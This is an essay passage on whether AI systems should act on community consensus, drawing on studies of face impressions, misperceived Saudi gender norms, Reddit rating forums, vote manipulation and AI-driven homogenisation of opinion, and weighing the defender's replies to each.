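People's first impressions of faces overlap enough for a model to predict them moderately well. But the experiments that showed this used computer-generated faces, so there was no real person who could be honest or dishonest. If a bank's AI system refused loans to people whose faces look untrustworthy to most customers, it would be acting on a shared belief that is only a stereotype.

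A defender of the proposal can reply that consensus should count only where agreement makes the answer correct. What counts as rude on r/santamonica depends largely on what its members think, but the informants in Guatemala who agreed that polio is not contagious were wrong. A group's agreement can make it true that a face looks trustworthy to them, but the bank's system would use that agreement to decide whether the person is trustworthy, which agreement can't make true.

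This reply works less well for faces that look "electable", where acting on an answer can be a bad idea even if agreement makes it correct. Suppose most voters agree that a certain kind of face belongs to a leader, and they vote accordingly. Candidates with such faces then win more votes, which helps to make the belief true. A party that used an AI system to choose candidates by their looks might be right about the votes, but it would be treating the other candidates unfairly and helping to keep the stereotype going.

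The defender could instead have the system report the belief and leave the choice to people. The system could tell the party that voters tend to prefer such faces and explain that this preference is not evidence of ability. This is perhaps only slightly better than having it choose the candidates automatically, because a party that asks which faces win votes probably intends to use the answer.

### Misread norms in Saudi Arabia

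"What the community believes" can also refer to several things. Social scientists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people in a group do, from an injunctive norm, which is what they think ought to be done. People can be mistaken about either.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found a large mistake of this kind. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, for sessions of 30 people from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses.

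The researchers also surveyed about 1,500 young married men across the country. The three measures below would give a developer very different impressions of the community.

| What the researchers measured | Kind of information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the man's wife works outside the home | What people do | 4% yes |
| Whether women should be allowed to | What people think is right | 82% yes |
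| How many other men would agree | What people think others think | 92% guessed too low |

Some of the men might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, the researchers asked half of the national sample only how many statements on a list they supported, so that nobody could tell which ones. The results implied that 80% supported women working, almost the same as with direct questions.

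A system that learned from behaviour might infer that Saudi men oppose women working, although a wife may stay at home for many other reasons. Asking men about other men's views would also make support for women working look weaker than it is. CCT users could easily make this second mistake, because Romney and colleagues intend the method for knowledge of a shared standard, not for personal preferences. If people have misread one another in the same way, CCT could return that misreading as the consensus and give the highest competence scores to the people whose misreading is most typical.

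The figures on guessing need careful reading, because someone who guessed that 75% of men would agree, when 82% did, counts as underestimating but still knows what the majority thinks. Small errors do no harm if a developer needs only the majority's answer. They matter more if the moderator treats close questions differently from settled ones.

Correcting the mistake changed what people did. The researchers told half of the men in Riyadh how many others in their session had agreed. All of them then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the service, and the information raised this share by nine percentage points. Three to five months later, the informed men were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (up ten points from 6%) or interviewed for one (up five points from 1%). The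 study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found jobs.

The information also affected women directly. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, which they could do at home or, for 20% more pay, in a shopping mall. Telling them about the 82% figure raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to about 33%.

Saudi Arabia isn't unusual in this respect. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. They were also asked whether employers should give women priority for leadership jobs. On that question, people in less gender-equal countries underestimated support, while people in more gender-equal countries overestimated it. A developer therefore can't correct for these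 errors by assuming that people always underestimate support for women. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to people giving too much weight to minority views and exaggerating the differences between men and women.

Even an accurate measure of private opinion depends on the question asked. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. The students also strongly supported women working and underestimated other students' support. Yet only 14% of the men and 23% of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and students guessed this lack of support fairly accurately. Correcting their underestimate of support for women working did not make their views on family life more favourable, and it made one related belief less favourable.

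An AI careers adviser could therefore find one "Saudi consensus" for encouraging a mother to apply for a job and another for warning her against it. The defender's earlier restriction helps here, because members' views determine whether a community approves of working mothers but can't settle the factual question of whether children suffer.

The defender can also recommend encoding what people privately think is right and telling them what the survey found. Reporting the belief may do more good here than acting on it, because people can then reconsider what they do. But reporting it isn't neutral, since the report changed which jobs women applied for.

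A more basic problem is that the main surveys asked married men. Suppose only 20% of them had approved of women working, rather than 82%. Few people who care about women's freedom would think a careers adviser should therefore discourage a woman from applying. If they are right, the 82% doesn't justify encouraging her either. It helps her predict how people might react, but the decision is hers whatever the figure.

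### Agreement that moderators enforce

Gürkan and Suchow's 2022 study of r/truerateme, a Reddit forum with a fixed scale for rating faces, shows how people can come to agree because others enforce agreement. Moderators warned people who rated a face too high or too low, and other members voted the ratings up or down. The study analysed 173,331 ratings that 16,718 users gave to 46,107 posts between October 2017 and June 2021, about ten ratings per user and fewer than four per post.

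On r/truerateme, ratings became closer to the consensus as users gained experience. People whose first ratings were close to it also tended to stay longer (a correlation of .38). On the less strict r/rateme, ratings did not converge, even among long-standing members. This suggests that enforcement on r/truerateme helped produce the agreement, although the two forums may also attract different people. Gürkan and Suchow could not tell whether users learned the standard or those who disagreed left.

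The moderators did not need to intervene often. According to the fitted model, they commented on at most about 17% of ratings, even when the error was large. Much of the pressure to follow the consensus may have come from votes. The model implies that the share of upvotes halves when a rating is only about a tenth of a point from the consensus on the ten-point scale. This estimate is hard to take literally, partly because Reddit doesn't publish the number of voters, so the model had to infer it.

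The model also assumes that moderators know the consensus very well, so it treats their warnings as evidence of what the community thinks. It can't detect when a few moderators invented the standard and everyone else went along with it. If a developer trained an AI moderator on such data, it might notify users that "members agree" with a rule that members follow only to avoid a warning. The AI moderator would then enforce the rule, and the next survey would find even more agreement.

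A defender can fairly reply that enforcement is normal. Leibo and colleagues define a norm partly by the approval and disapproval that sustain it, so a developer who rejected every enforced belief would have few norms left to encode. Children learn good manners because adults correct them, and that doesn't make the manners fake.

A better test is whether people would keep the standard if they were free to reject it. Users of r/truerateme can leave, and r/rateme offers them a similar forum with looser rules, so the strict scale resembles the rules of a game they chose to play. People can't leave a country so easily. Leibo and colleagues also note that norms of polite conversation can suppress political discussion that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian government is. Private surveys would help to distinguish the two cases, especially if they included people who had left the community,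 because a survey of r/truerateme's current members would miss those who disagreed enough to leave.

### A minority harmed by the majority's norm

Most of r/santamonica's members might enjoy jokes about the accents of hotel cleaners. If cleaners make up 5% of the forum and everybody else approves of the jokes, approval is 95%. CCT would also give the cleaners' answers less weight. The moderator would have a strong consensus for leaving the jokes up, and the people hurt by them would have almost no influence on that consensus.

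Looking for disagreement won't reveal every harm, because people sometimes accept norms that treat them unfairly. Leibo and colleagues cite research finding that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks at work, are asked by co-workers to do so more often, and agree more often. An AI assistant that assigned such tasks to whoever usually accepts them could have everyone's agreement and still be unfair. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel similarly argues that people with few opportunities may learn to want less and mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more.

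Defenders of consensus usually answer by adding rights that no consensus can override. Gabriel recommends considering human rights because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, and people can accept them for different reasons. A system with this constraint would refuse to help with an oppressive practice even if most of the society approved of it.

Human rights are most useful for ruling out the most serious harms. Gabriel acknowledges that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to things such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A joke about an accent probably violates no human right, so the moderator would still have to rely on the 95%. For such cases, a developer could count the people who are harmed separately and require some support from them, much as bridging methods do. That would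 protect the cleaners from the jokes, but it would not protect the women who have come to accept the extra work.

Adding rights also limits the authority of consensus. If rights bind because most societies accept them, a wide enough change of opinion could remove them, and if they bind whatever people think, agreement is not the final authority. Gabriel looks for widely endorsed principles, but also warns against tying AI too firmly to today's moral views, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. This is compatible with the modest premise, which is only that agreement gives some reason to act. Other considerations may determine when that reason is too weak.

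### Gaming a known rule

Even a consensus that deserves respect becomes less reliable once people know how a system uses it. Suppose the moderator removes any joke whose average disrespect rating is above 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Five members honestly rate a joke 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so the joke stays. If the member who gave the 8 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4 and the moderator removes the joke. Using the median would prevent this, since it is 5 in both cases.

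CCT's continuous version offers some protection because it corrects for habitual exaggeration, which it treats as a response bias. It is less able to correct for someone who exaggerates only about jokes on one subject.

Weighting people by competence also lets a small group manipulate the result. In the earlier true/false example, Ana's answer (competence .9) multiplied the odds in its favour by 19, and Carla's (.5) by only 3. Three regulars who know the forum's standards well could answer honestly on 99 comments, earn a competence of .9 each, and then agree to give the same false answer on the hundredth. Their combined factor of 6,859 (19³) would outweigh the 6,561 (3⁸) of eight ordinary members with a competence of .5 who all disagreed.

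iDLC-CCT might put such a bloc in a group of its own if its members lied often enough. That would protect everyone else's consensus, but it would also turn a conspiracy into a "community" with norms for the moderator to consider. A bloc that lied about only one comment would probably go unnoticed.

Every rule for combining opinions has problems. Gabriel cites results in social choice theory, beginning with Condorcet and the economist Kenneth Arrow, which show that any consistent method of combining individual rankings into a collective one must violate some mild conditions of reasonableness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite also proved in the 1970s that, when three or more outcomes are possible, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking under any non-random voting rule, unless one person decides everything. A simple majority vote between "keep" and "remove"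 avoids this problem, because nobody can help their preferred side by voting against it.

A developer could keep the rule secret, but then people could not check how the moderator reaches its decisions, and transparency is one of the proposal's main attractions. Choosing respondents at random would be better. If 50 people in a forum of 10,000 formed a bloc, a random sample of 30 would usually contain none of them. Members could still defeat this by creating many fake accounts, so the developer would also need to check that each account belongs to a different person.

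### When people learn their views from AI

People's answers could also become less independent even if nobody tries to cheat. If many members of r/santamonica ask the same chatbot whether a joke is acceptable, their opinions may move towards its answers, and a later survey would then partly measure the chatbot's influence.

There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches. The variety of writing styles fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared and kept falling with heavier use, but the overall meaning of the texts did not change. This is weak evidence that beliefs are becoming more alike, since two people can express opposite opinions in the same style.

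Using AI can also make people's ideas more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer's 2026 meta-analysis, which Lee (2026) describes in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. It found a small but statistically significant increase in how similar their work was. In one of the best-known experiments, with 293 writers, those who could use up to five AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers judged 8.1% more novel but that were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI, even though it made the group's work less varied.

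Studies of opinion writing are closer to what a survey measures. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with a positive AI assistant, a critical one or none. People who had an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, and their topics differed systematically. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people's opinions also moved towards the assistant's in a later survey. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, reports that such an effect was still present weeks later and extended to views on the death penalty.

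Researchers had set up these assistants to take a side, so the experiments show that AI can move opinions, but not how much ordinary chatbots move them. If different chatbots pushed people in different directions, their users' opinions might even become more varied. The worry is greater if popular chatbots lean the same way. The nearly identical answers that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that they may.

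Another experiment measured agreement within groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people prepared for a discussion with an AI that prompted them to reflect, some used static material, and a control group did neither. During discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points with the AI, 0.45 with the static material and 0.37 in the control group. The gap therefore narrowed about two-thirds as much without any preparation as it did with the AI. The extra agreement might be a benefit, if the AI helped people understand one another's reasons, or the AI might have steered their opinions. The paper raises both possibilities when it discusses how opinions shifted after reflection.

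The sources people consult may be narrowing too. A study led by the University of Copenhagen found that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does, according to the university's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that even the most varied of 27 systems trailed web search by nearly 19%. But the systems drew on a wider range of claims than systems from three years earlier, so this part of the problem may be shrinking.

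Nobody yet knows how large the long-term effect on beliefs will be. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that most studies cover single sessions or limited samples, and Sourati and colleagues say long-term research is lacking. The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi is more optimistic, pointing out in the same Chinese account that new small-scale cultures have kept emerging despite globalisation. The article adds that some people now avoid words that sound like AI, a sign of resistance, at least in style.

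Even a small effect could matter if it repeated. Suppose 60% of r/santamonica's members find a kind of joke disrespectful, and a popular chatbot always agrees with them. Each year, half of the members who disagree ask the chatbot, and a fifth of those change their minds. The minority then shrinks by a tenth each year, and after five years the majority has grown from 60% to about 76%. A CCT analysis would show a stronger consensus, although the members had learned nothing from one another, and nobody would notice the drift from the final survey alone. These numbers are invented, and in reality some people would probably change their minds in the other direction.

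Sourati and colleagues report that people increasingly use AI to answer open-ended survey questions about their own beliefs and behaviour. If two respondents paste in answers from the same chatbot, they violate CCT's assumption that respondents answer independently, much as if one had copied the other. Ratings on a scale may be safer than written answers, because respondents gain less by asking a chatbot for a number.

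An AI moderator would also influence what a forum's members find acceptable, because newcomers learn the forum's standards partly by seeing which comments it leaves up. If it removed every joke about landlords, people who joined later might come to see such jokes as unacceptable, and their answers would appear to confirm that the moderator had been right.

A defender could say that people have always taken opinions from teachers, newspapers and friends, and that a belief is no less theirs because it came from a chatbot. This is reasonable if they have thought about the belief and still hold it. The argument gives weaker support to a moderator that justifies a rule by citing members' agreement when its own decisions produced much of that agreement.

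A developer can estimate how much of a new consensus the AI moderator created. One way is to survey members before the moderator starts work, introduce it in a randomly chosen half of the participating forums, and then repeat the survey in all of them. If agreement rises more in the forums with the moderator, the difference is a fair estimate of its effect.
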